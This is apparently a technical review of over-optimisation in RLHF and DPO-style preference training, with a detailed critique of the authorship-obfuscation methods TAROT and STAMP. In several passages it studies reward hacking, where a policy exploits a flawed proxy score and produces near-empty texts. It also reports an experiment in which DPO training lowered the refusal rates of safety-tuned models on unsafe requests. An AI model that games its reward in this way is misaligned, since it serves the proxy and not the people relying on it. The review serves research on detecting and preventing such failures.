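With $\beta = 0.05$, putting the log-ratio in the reward instead of where GRPO usually puts it improved Qwen's results by a relative average of 6.2 per cent on mathematics and 19.1 per cent on science questions outside the training task. The reward came from an exact check of the answer, so these experiments did not test whether the better placement reduces exploitation of a flawed score.

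Other work tries to improve the estimates. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of GRPO's estimate with the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, which is correct on average when the texts are sampled from the current policy. After the first update on a batch, the texts come from an earlier version of the policy, and some bias returns. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by computing the divergence over all possible next tokens at each step, instead of using only the sampled token.

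## Over-optimisation in DPO, where no reward model is queried

DPO has no scorer to exploit during training, but it can still over-optimise because the policy defines an implicit reward $h_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this reward as the proxy and points out that the policy is always the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward. PPO optimises the policy against an existing reward, whereas each DPO update changes the implicit reward and the policy together, so an error in that reward is already an error in what the model writes. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward of 0.4 for a near-empty text means the policy writes it about 55 times as often as the reference does.

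The preference pairs constrain only the differences in implicit reward between the texts they contain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data consist of two contradictory pairs, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy can therefore minimise the loss by splitting all its probability evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, or by putting nearly all of it on $y_3$, which appears in neither pair, and splitting the rest evenly.

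They also trained a small network to choose among three actions at each step, using a single preference between two sequences. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. This can happen far more with real preference data, which cover a tiny fraction of the texts a model could write.

### Win rates that rise and fall

The main experiments trained models to summarise forum posts from the Reddit TL;DR dataset. Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of $\beta$ to produce different distances from the reference. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate replaced the gold score.

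They compared three losses. With $m = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the margin between the preferred and the rejected text, the loss on one pair is

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2, \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-m).$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's is flat once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's goes back up.

For all three, the win rate rose, peaked and then declined as the KL divergence grew. Most runs with a weak constraint did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse as the divergence kept increasing, so a designer who evaluates only the finished model would miss the peak.

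Under the same settings, the 1B model drifted furthest from the reference and deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than the other two losses, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline. Text length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse.

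The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula.

DPO's training statistics are poor indicators of over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs. For IPO they found a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both the win rate and the training statistics. A privacy project that uses DPO therefore has to generate texts from several checkpoints and run a held-out attacker on them, even though training requires neither step.

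### How the preferred text can become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin, so the loss can fall even when the preferred rewrite becomes less probable. For example, we can compare two policies, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference that gives the preferred and rejected rewrites a probability of 0.30 each.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred rewrite | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
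| Rejected rewrite | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| All other texts | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.616 |

Policy A doubles the probability of the preferred rewrite and halves that of the rejected one, so the ratio of preferred to rejected rises by a factor of 4. Policy B halves the probability of the preferred rewrite and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of its previous value, so the ratio rises by a factor of 5 and the loss is lower than Policy A's. However, Policy B produces something other than these two rewrites 82 per cent of the time.

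Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They showed that it can occur even with short texts and little data by training three models on one prompt at a time, with single words as the preferred and rejected responses. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and much of it went to "Yes". When the same model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability moved largely to harmless variants of "Yes" with a different capital or a leading space.

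The explanation lies in how a model represents words. It computes a vector for the text so far and compares it with a vector for each possible next token, and a closer match makes the token more likely. One DPO step shifts the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose that a single number describes each word, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, so the step changes the three words' scores in proportion to

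$$\text{Never: } -0.75, \qquad \text{No: } -0.5, \qquad \text{Yes: } +0.5.$$

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, and "Yes" has gained on both. What the two words had in common cancelled out in the subtraction, and here that was their negative meaning. (The sketch leaves out the changes that training makes to the token vectors themselves.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues computed a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability as the score increased, but became more likely when the score was low. The number of edits between the two responses did not predict the effect.

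In their most worrying experiment, they used DPO to try to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. Since the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for over 70 per cent of the requests. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

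Privacy data can easily have the same structure. If an assistant already withholds a phone number most of the time, two sampled answers will often both withhold it, and training on a preference between them might shift probability towards answers that disclose it. Two rewrites of one blog post by the same SFT model are also likely to be similar. Even when both texts in a pair are private, the displaced probability may go to texts that are not.

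### When displacement is harmless

The probability of the preferred text can fall while the policy improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as preferred summaries became less likely, and declined only later. If both texts in a pair are mediocre, a policy has to move away from both to write something better. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which DPO does this, raising the probability of the best response even though the data never include it. This works because the model's features link that response to the ones in the data. The same extrapolation could overshoot in privacy work. If the preferred rewrite usually has slightly less detail than the rejected one, a policy that continues in that direction ends up with near-empty text, and DPO queries no scorer with a utility term that would penalise it.

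The size of the drop can also mislead, because a few outlier tokens account for much of it. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined the drop token by token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. These outliers help explain why DPO can improve a model's writing while the preferred responses become less likely.

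Their remedy adds a penalty for changing the total probability of the two texts in a pair. In simplified form it is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

and in practice they adjust each probability for the text's length. In the example above, Policy A pays $0.05\lambda$ and Policy B pays $1.45\lambda$, so even $\lambda = 0.01$ is enough to make Policy A the better of the two. On the Llama model, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9 per cent on general benchmarks. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for a remedy in the derivation of the loss, by replacing the KL divergence with others that resist displacement.

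### What beta controls in DPO

The DPO loss is derived from an objective in which $\beta$ is the strength of a KL penalty on texts that the policy writes. DPO training computes log-ratios only for texts in the pairs, so $\beta$ does not set the strength of that penalty during training.

Suppose the reference writes two rewrites with probability of almost exactly 0.5 each, and the data compare only these two. A policy gives each of them 0.45 and spends the remaining 0.10 on a strange 50-token text, to which the reference gives an average of 0.02 per token. The two log-ratios are equal, so the DPO loss is the same as for the reference. The KL divergence is about

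$$0.9\,\log 0.9 + 0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.02^{50}} \approx 19 \text{ nats}.$$

Song and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference policy never generates some text, a policy can fit the true rewards almost perfectly on all the text the reference does generate and still have an infinite KL divergence from it. By contrast, with an explicit reward of limited range, the optimum of the PPO objective has a divergence of at most the range divided by $\beta$, or 10 nats for a reward between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$.

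$\beta$ sets how far apart the two log-ratios in a pair must be to match the preferences. If one text wins three times out of four, the target gap is $\log(3)/\beta$, which is 11 nats for $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.2 for $\beta = 0.5$. If it always wins, no finite gap is large enough for any $\beta$. This is normal in privacy work, because a fixed attacker or embedding ranks the same two rewrites the same way every time. IPO avoids the problem by using a fixed target margin, which probably explains why it drifted less.

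In practice, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, as Rafailov and colleagues saw with all three losses. It does so by changing how training proceeds over a limited number of steps, and it guarantees nothing about texts outside the preference pairs.

Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on texts sampled from the current policy. These samples need no labels, so a privacy project could use HyPO without running its attacker again. On TL;DR, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and lowered the divergence.

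| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the larger DPO model had drifted by more than a nat per token. HyPO's divergence was still large, and its win rate was below PPO's in comparable experiments.

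### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, by Huang, Zhan and colleagues, changes the loss itself. DPO applies a logarithm to the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their method, χPO, uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

instead, and clips the resulting margin. This corresponds to penalising the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence. The logarithm stays because it keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation of a DPO-style loss requires.

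For large ratios, $z$ is much bigger than $\log z$, so a high implicit reward no longer requires an enormous change in probability. A reward with range $R$ can multiply a text's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty, but only by roughly $1 + R/\beta$ under the combined penalty. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

In the three-rewrite example with $\beta = 0.05$, the combined penalty cuts the share of near-empty texts from 88 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The best policy then produces the careful rewrite 99 per cent of the time, and the true value rises from 0.08 to 0.69. A small enough $\beta$ still makes the near-empty text dominate. Its probability reaches one half when $\beta$ falls to about 0.067 under the KL penalty and to about 0.0008 under the combined penalty.

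The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$ that one might have hoped to learn. Let $J$ be the expected true reward, $n$ the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. With a suitable $\beta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ \lesssim\ V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

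Here $R$ is the upper limit of the true reward and $V$ is a limit on differences in the implicit reward. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the reference's texts cover $\pi^*$. It is about 2.5 for a policy that always writes the careful rewrite and 1,000 for one that always writes the near-empty text. χPO can therefore compete with the careful-rewrite policy after relatively few pairs, even if those pairs contain no information about near-empty texts. DPO's error instead depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, because the policy can shift towards any text that is overrated.

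The guarantee requires that the pairs come from the reference policy, the model can represent the optimal policy, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the implicit rewards are bounded. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$, which nobody knows in advance. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 for $R = 1$ and about 22,000 for $R = 5$.

Privacy data fit the second condition poorly. A scorer that always ranks a pair the same way does not follow a Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards. A majority vote among several attackers can even produce a cycle, in which rewrite A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the same type of guarantee for general preferences of this kind. The theorem also defines the "true reward" as whatever produced the preferences, so if a weak attacker labelled the pairs, the guarantee applies to that attacker's score.

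The experiments used TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives percentage win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

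At the usual setting, $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. A bad setting harms χPO much less, though it also lost 8 points between the second and fourth passes at $\beta = 0.05$. Like the bounded rewards in PPO, χPO mainly widens the range of settings that give a good policy.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that real pairs often do not come from the reference policy. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Their method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each. When generating, it favours responses that are reasonably probable under every version. Their guarantee does not require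 knowing where the pairs came from, but covers only a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and responses. In tests, PEPO improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. In a privacy project, it would help with texts that the pairs cover poorly, but if one attacker labelled all the subsets, every version would learn that attacker's blind spots.

### Offline pairs or fresh samples

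*Online* or *iterative* DPO, which trains on freshly ranked pairs from the current policy, usually beats training on a fixed set of pairs, but it brings back the need for a scorer. In Song and colleagues' theoretical explanation, online methods need the reference policy to cover only policies near it, whereas offline DPO needs it to cover every policy that training might produce. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that no theorem links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. PPO and GRPO optimise the reward directly, although from noisy estimates.

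Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, instead credits much of the advantage to the explicit preference model that ranks the new texts. Zhang's method trains such a model on the fixed pairs and uses its outputs to train the policy offline. It performed about as well as iterative DPO in 42 per cent less training time. If this explanation is right, a privacy project could get part of the benefit without fresh samples by using the attacker's graded scores, which show how much better one rewrite is than another, instead of reducing each pair to a winner and a loser.

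Online training also depends more on the quality of the scorer. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model did substantially worse in online DPO when a fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model ranked its outputs than when a dedicated reward model ranked them. A small attacker model used in training could cause the same problem.

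Fixed pairs are still useful for some tasks where online training is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents, which are one such case, on about 21,000 pairs. It uses an evaluator model to score several attempts at each task, then pairs each of the two best with each of the two worst. Choosing from the extremes probably makes the pairs more distinct, which should reduce displacement if the attempts differ in substance. A designer of privacy data could do the same by sampling eight rewrites instead of two.

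### Strict offline training before online training

Developers often use DPO first and online reinforcement learning afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy that stays close to the reference in the first stage is more likely to exploit the reward in the second, contrary to the usual view.

In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$. Each version then continued training online on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The true measure was the share of correct answers. Reward hacking was measured by rescaling the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the accuracy from the reward, and adding up this gap over the steps at which it was positive. The total was 31.1 for $\beta = 0.31$, 43.0 for $\beta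 = 1.0$ and 145.8 for $\beta = 2.38$, so the strictest DPO training led to the most reward hacking by this measure.

The evidence is weak. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The strength of the online KL penalty also rose with $\beta$, so the versions differed in both stages. For most of the training, the rescaled reward was below the rescaled accuracy, which made the gap negative, and the total excludes those steps. For the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as far as −3 million, which suggests that the starting value in the denominator was close to zero.

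Their explanation also has problems. They propose that strict DPO training makes a model's outputs less varied, which leaves online training fewer ways to improve the model. But entropy, a standard measure of variety, was nearly the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with $\beta$, the reverse of what they claim. The strictest version's outputs were also the closest to the reward models' training data, though the three reward models disagreed about them slightly more.

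The possibility still deserves a better test, because a designer who sets a high $\beta$ for safety would want to know if the high value backfires. A better test would use the same online penalty for every version, repeat each run several times and include more values of $\beta$. For privacy, it would measure the success rate of a held-out attacker instead of accuracy on mathematics problems.

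## Hiding an author's style with PPO and with DPO

Deleting names and places from a text leaves the author's writing habits intact, and those can be enough to identify the author. In *TAROT*, released in 2024 and presented at a workshop on privacy in language processing in April 2025, Loiseau and colleagues instead trained a small model to rewrite the whole text. They trained it once with PPO and once with DPO, using the same two scores, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

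Loiseau and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 medium (about 380 million parameters) that other researchers had fine-tuned to simplify text. Simplifying a text drops detail and flattens its phrasing, so this SFT model hides some of an author's style before training with a reward. They trained on Yelp reviews and needed no author labels, because both scores can be computed without knowing who wrote a text. They tested the models on film reviews, blog posts and short academic essays.

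### Two embedding scores

The privacy reward uses LUAR, an authorship embedding of 512 numbers. The measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The utility reward uses GTE, a general-purpose embedding of 1,024 numbers that represents meaning. Write $L$ for the LUAR similarity between the original and the rewrite, and $G$ for the GTE similarity. The full reward is then

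$$R = (1 - L) + G = 1 + G - L.$$

An exact copy has $L = G = 1$ and receives a reward of 1. A rewrite receives a higher reward only if $G$ is larger than $L$, that is, if it is more similar to the original in meaning than in style.

LUAR compares each rewrite with its own original, but an attacker compares it with other texts by each suspect. If a policy turns everyone's reviews into short, plain sentences, every rewrite moves away from its original and the privacy reward rises. Differences between the authors may still remain, and an attacker who has seen other rewrites by the same policy can learn to recognise those differences. The policy can also lower $L$ by changing what the text is about, if the embedding responds to subject matter as well as style.

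### Building the preference pairs

PPO used the sum $R$ directly, with a KL coefficient of 0.2. DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, learned from pairs of rewrites by the SFT model. Loiseau and colleagues kept a pair only if its privacy rewards differed by more than 0.10 and its utility rewards by less than 0.05. They labelled the rewrite with the higher privacy reward as preferred.

Suppose rewrite A has a privacy reward of 0.25 and a utility reward of 0.80, while B has 0.10 and 0.83. The DPO algorithm keeps the pair, with A as the preferred rewrite. If A's utility were only 0.60, the DPO algorithm would discard the pair because the utility gap would be too large, whereas PPO would favour B because its total reward would be higher, at 0.93 against 0.85.

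In every remaining pair, the more private text also has the higher total, by more than 0.05. The pairs are therefore ranked consistently with PPO's reward, but none is a case in which meaning outweighs privacy. DPO learns to prefer privacy, and utility only determines which pairs it trains on. The preferred text can be up to 0.05 less faithful than the rejected one, and DPO may widen this difference far beyond any in the pairs.

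DPO also pushes the model much harder than PPO does. The best policy for PPO's penalised objective multiplies the odds of one rewrite against another by $e^{\Delta R/0.2}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in total reward. For a pair that barely passes the filter, with a privacy gap of 0.10 and equal utility, that factor is about 1.65. DPO ignores the size of the gap and keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. Reducing the loss on one pair from 0.693 to 0.1 requires multiplying the odds by $e^{22.5}$, or about six billion. Three passes through the data may not get that far, but DPO's loss still favours much larger changes than PPO's objective does.

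### Removing one reward at a time

Loiseau and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two rewards. The table gives the average similarities after training and the full reward $R$ calculated from them.

| Training reward | PPO: $L$ | PPO: $G$ | PPO: $R$ | DPO: $L$ | DPO: $G$ | DPO: $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.975 | 0.993 | 1.018 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| Privacy only | 0.403 | 0.421 | 1.018 | 0.706 | 0.633 | 0.927 |
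| Both | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.894 | 0.915 | 0.738 | 0.823 |

With the utility reward alone, the models tended to copy the original. Training on the privacy reward alone led to the near-empty texts, and PPO moved much further from the original than DPO did. PPO could keep rewarding ever shorter texts, while DPO's fixed pairs offered some protection against a bad reward.

The bottom row is odd because PPO was trained on both rewards to maximise $R$, yet it reached only 0.894, less than an exact copy would score. The two PPO models each trained on half of the reward scored higher on the full reward than this one did.

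The KL penalty could explain this. At a coefficient of 0.2, moving 0.62 nats further from the SFT model cancels a reward difference of 0.124, so the penalised objective no longer favours copying if copying moves the policy that far. The penalty also discourages a consistent change of style, since an extra 0.3 of reward offsets only 1.5 nats over a whole rewrite. Ending a text early can incur a smaller KL penalty than changing its style, which may be why PPO still collapsed to a few words when privacy was the only reward.

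The other explanation is that the optimisation failed. The SFT model's scores would help decide between the two, because they would show whether PPO raised the reward at all, but the ablation does not include them.

Better optimisation might not have helped. The equal-weight sum gives the same score, 1.018, to a model that copies and to one that writes a few words, and a lower score to the rewrites the designers wanted. Unless PPO could have found rewrites that balanced style and meaning much better, a weaker penalty or a longer run might have led to one of those two useless behaviours.

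### The held-out attacker

For each test set, Loiseau and colleagues trained a held-out attacker, a DeBERTa-v3 classifier, on original texts to predict the author. They measured utility with similar classifiers that predicted whether a film review was positive, which of 13 topics a blog post covered, or a yes-or-no label called "background" for the essays. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent, followed by the utility classifier's.

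| Test set | Original | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 10 authors | 99.78 / 73.51 | 62.50 / 64.51 | 88.89 / 63.54 | 34.74 / 57.14 |
| Film reviews, 20 authors | 99.80 / 79.46 | 80.00 / 39.47 | 71.67 / 47.37 | 17.34 / 60.72 |
| Blogs, 10 authors | 61.05 / 46.73 | 32.44 / 40.41 | 29.14 / 35.38 | 23.97 / 24.57 |
| Blogs, 20 authors | 61.14 / 53.80 | 28.28 / 40.10 | 33.62 / 42.30 | 16.42 / 28.39 |
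| Essays, 10 authors | 70.37 / 100 | 26.85 / 90.00 | 35.19 / 90.00 | 22.22 / 86.67 |
| Essays, 20 authors | 42.86 / 86.11 | 21.23 / 75.00 | 17.86 / 72.22 | 16.67 / 64.18 |

DPO protected authors better than the SFT model on all six test sets. PPO did better than the SFT model on three and worse on three. Averaged over the six, the attacker identified 41.9 per cent of authors after SFT, 46.1 per cent after PPO and 21.9 per cent after DPO. Average utility was 58.2 per cent for SFT and 58.5 per cent for PPO. PPO training may have changed little that affected either classifier's results, which would explain these figures more simply than Loiseau and colleagues' claim that PPO preserved utility. It would also support the diagnosis of failed optimisation.

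LUAR similarity, the training score, was nearly the same for PPO (0.931) and DPO (0.915), yet the attacker's accuracy on film reviews by ten authors differed by 54 percentage points. GTE similarity differed more, at 0.825 for PPO and 0.738 for DPO, so much of DPO's protection may have come from changes in content, which the privacy score was not designed to measure. The ablation's averages may come from different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

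The loss of utility is clearest on blogs. On posts by ten bloggers, the SFT model lowered the attacker's accuracy by 28.6 points and the topic classifier's by 6.3. Going from SFT to DPO lowered the attacker's accuracy by a further 8.5 points and the topic classifier's by 15.8. The extra privacy appears to be real, because the held-out attacker did worse, so this is a privacy–utility trade-off, though a poor one. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because the posts are short, and changing a few words can alter most of a short text's meaning. Some loss may also be unavoidable, because a blogger who mostly writes about one topic is easier to recognise when the rewritten post keeps that topic.

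### Fluent text with different content

Loiseau and colleagues also measured how much of the original wording and meaning survived in rewrites of the film reviews by ten authors. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a rewrite shares with the original. The acceptability score comes from a classifier that judges whether a text is well-formed English, without comparing it with the original.

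| | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 69.31 |
| SFT | 34.04 | 85.58 | 66.66 |
| PPO | 29.36 | 84.50 | 74.46 |
| DPO | 17.27 | 80.56 | 81.10 |

DPO's rewrites scored higher for acceptable English than the original reviews, but were also the furthest from them in content. Low word overlap is partly intended, since hiding an author's style requires changing the wording. The acceptability score does not measure whether a fluent rewrite keeps the review's meaning or invents new content.

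In one published example, the original review praises Walter Matthau for playing an old man who hangs around Central Park telling outrageous lies, and ends by giving the film five stars. In the DPO version, Matthau himself lives in Central Park and struggles to balance being "a good friend and being funny". The rewrite omits the film and the reviewer's verdict. It may protect the reviewer, but it makes false statements about a named actor. PPO kept more of the review, including the closing "5 stars", which also gives the attacker a clue if the reviewer ends every review that way.

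Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge the risk of plausible falsehoods but defend the rewrites by arguing that utility depends on the task. They support this with a second test, in which they trained new sentiment classifiers on the rewritten film reviews. These classifiers were more accurate than the one trained and tested on original reviews, and the PPO and DPO rewrites gave the best results. Perhaps the rewrites state their verdicts more bluntly, which would help someone training a sentiment classifier but not someone who wants to read about the film. The result did not hold for blogs, where retraining could not restore the lost topics.

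### Shorter texts and small samples

Length may explain part of the protection. The film reviews by ten authors average 393 tokens, while the example code on Hugging Face's *TAROT DPO* page limits the output to 128 new tokens. The experiments may have used another limit, but Loiseau and colleagues confirm that their method tends to shorten texts, especially long ones, because GPT-2 can handle only a limited amount of text at once. An attacker with a third of the words has less evidence of who wrote them, whatever their style. One way to test this would be to cut the original reviews to the length of the rewrites and run the attacker on those. If its accuracy on the shortened originals fell to about 60 per cent, the SFT model's apparent disguise would be mostly due to length.

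The number of rewrites in each test is also uncertain. Loiseau and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of each dataset for testing, which would be 1,000 of the film reviews by ten authors. But a percentage of 1,000 texts has at most one decimal place, so the accuracy could not be 88.89 per cent. That figure is eight ninths, rounded, and a test with fewer than about 1,800 texts can produce it only if the number of texts is a multiple of nine. An average over authors or batches could also produce it, so the test was not necessarily small.

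The difference matters a great deal for PPO's worst result. If the figures came from 18 PPO rewrites and 16 SFT rewrites, the gap between 88.89 and 62.50 per cent would be less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. With twenty times as many texts, it would be about eight standard errors. On film reviews by twenty authors, the sentiment accuracies of 39.47 and 47.37 per cent match 15 and 18 correct answers out of 38. If only 38 texts were tested, both results would be consistent with tossing a coin. Readers can check the actual numbers of texts in the evaluation code.

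The essay tests were small. The two datasets contain 196 and 362 essays, so a test set of one tenth has about 20 texts in the first and 36 in the second, and one essay changes the accuracy by about 5 or nearly 3 points. DPO's advantage over SFT is about 4.6 points on both essay datasets, which amounts to one or two essays. Its advantage on film reviews is much larger and is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test set was very small.

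The experiment also does not show where over-optimisation begins. Loiseau and colleagues report one final model per method, using the best settings they found in a limited search. They do not report results for different KL coefficients, divergences from the SFT model or scores at intermediate checkpoints. The two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes. The results support the claim that this DPO model hid authors better than this PPO model, but not that DPO is the better algorithm for the task. A PPO run with a KL coefficient of 0.02 might have reversed the order.

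### Attackers that train on the rewrites

Anyone can download the *TAROT* models, so a determined attacker can use them to rewrite known texts by each suspect and train on the results. Loiseau and colleagues tested two such attackers, one trained on an equal mix of original and rewritten texts and the other on rewritten texts alone.

Both kinds of training helped attackers against older methods that replace individual words or phrases. On film reviews by ten authors, the attackers regained much of the accuracy they had lost to those edits. Methods that rewrite the whole text held up better, and Loiseau and colleagues describe theirs as the first approach shown to resist such attackers. However, the attacker trained on the mix did better against rewrites by GPT-3.5 and the DPO model.

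The DPO exception weakens the main result, because DPO's lead was measured against an attacker that had not been trained on rewritten texts. Part of that lead probably arose because the rewritten texts differed from the classifier's training data, even though some traces of the author remained. The PPO model's apparent resistance is also weak evidence, since an attacker that already identifies 89 per cent of authors has little room to improve.

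The mix may help where rewritten texts alone did not because the classifier learns each author's habits clearly from the original texts and learns from the rewrites which habits survive. The test samples were small, so the difference could also be noise. A more demanding test would give the attacker many rewrites of every known text, at several sampling settings, and keep adding training data until the attacker's accuracy levelled off.

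### The STAMP comparison

*STAMP*, a 2026 poster by Shi, Yuan and colleagues, looks like an independent check on these results. It compares its own method, which uses GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with both *TAROT* models on three datasets.

The privacy reward has three parts. The first is the entropy of an authorship classifier's predictions, which is highest when the classifier assigns every author the same probability. With ten candidates, a classifier that assigns 91 per cent to one wrong author and 1 per cent to each of the others has only 22 per cent of the maximum entropy. The policy therefore gains little by imitating another person, whereas a reward for wrong guesses would encourage imitation. The other two parts reward distance in style and penalise named entities that survive from the original. Shi and colleagues also give privacy more weight when a text's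 style is unusual, on the grounds that distinctive writers are easier to identify. A uniform weight would either leave those writers exposed or distort everybody else's texts unnecessarily.

The table shows the attacker's score followed by the sentiment classifier's. Both are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally and runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Yelp | Twitter | IMDb film reviews |
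|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.892 / 0.924 | 0.914 / 0.885 | 0.867 / 0.912 |
| *TAROT*, PPO | 0.515 / 0.805 | 0.641 / 0.791 | 0.889 / 0.775 |
| *TAROT*, DPO | 0.307 / 0.772 | 0.550 / 0.764 | 0.347 / 0.571 |
| *STAMP* | 0.292 / 0.809 | 0.311 / 0.814 | 0.352 / 0.819 |

Shi and colleagues probably copied three of their IMDb figures from the original experiment, so the IMDb column is not independent evidence about *TAROT*. PPO's 0.889 and DPO's 0.347 and 0.571 match the 88.89, 34.74 and 57.14 per cent that the original experiment reported for ten authors, although those were accuracies and not macro-F1. A new experiment with a different attacker would be unlikely to reproduce all three. If the PPO figure did come from the new attacker, rewriting would have made authors easier to identify than in the original text, where the attacker scored 0.867.

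Copying would also make the comparison of usefulness unfair. The sentiment classifier in the original experiment scored only 73.51 per cent on unaltered reviews, so DPO's score of 0.571 was 78 per cent of the starting utility. *STAMP*'s score of 0.819 was 90 per cent of a much higher start. The gap in retained utility is about half the gap between the raw scores.

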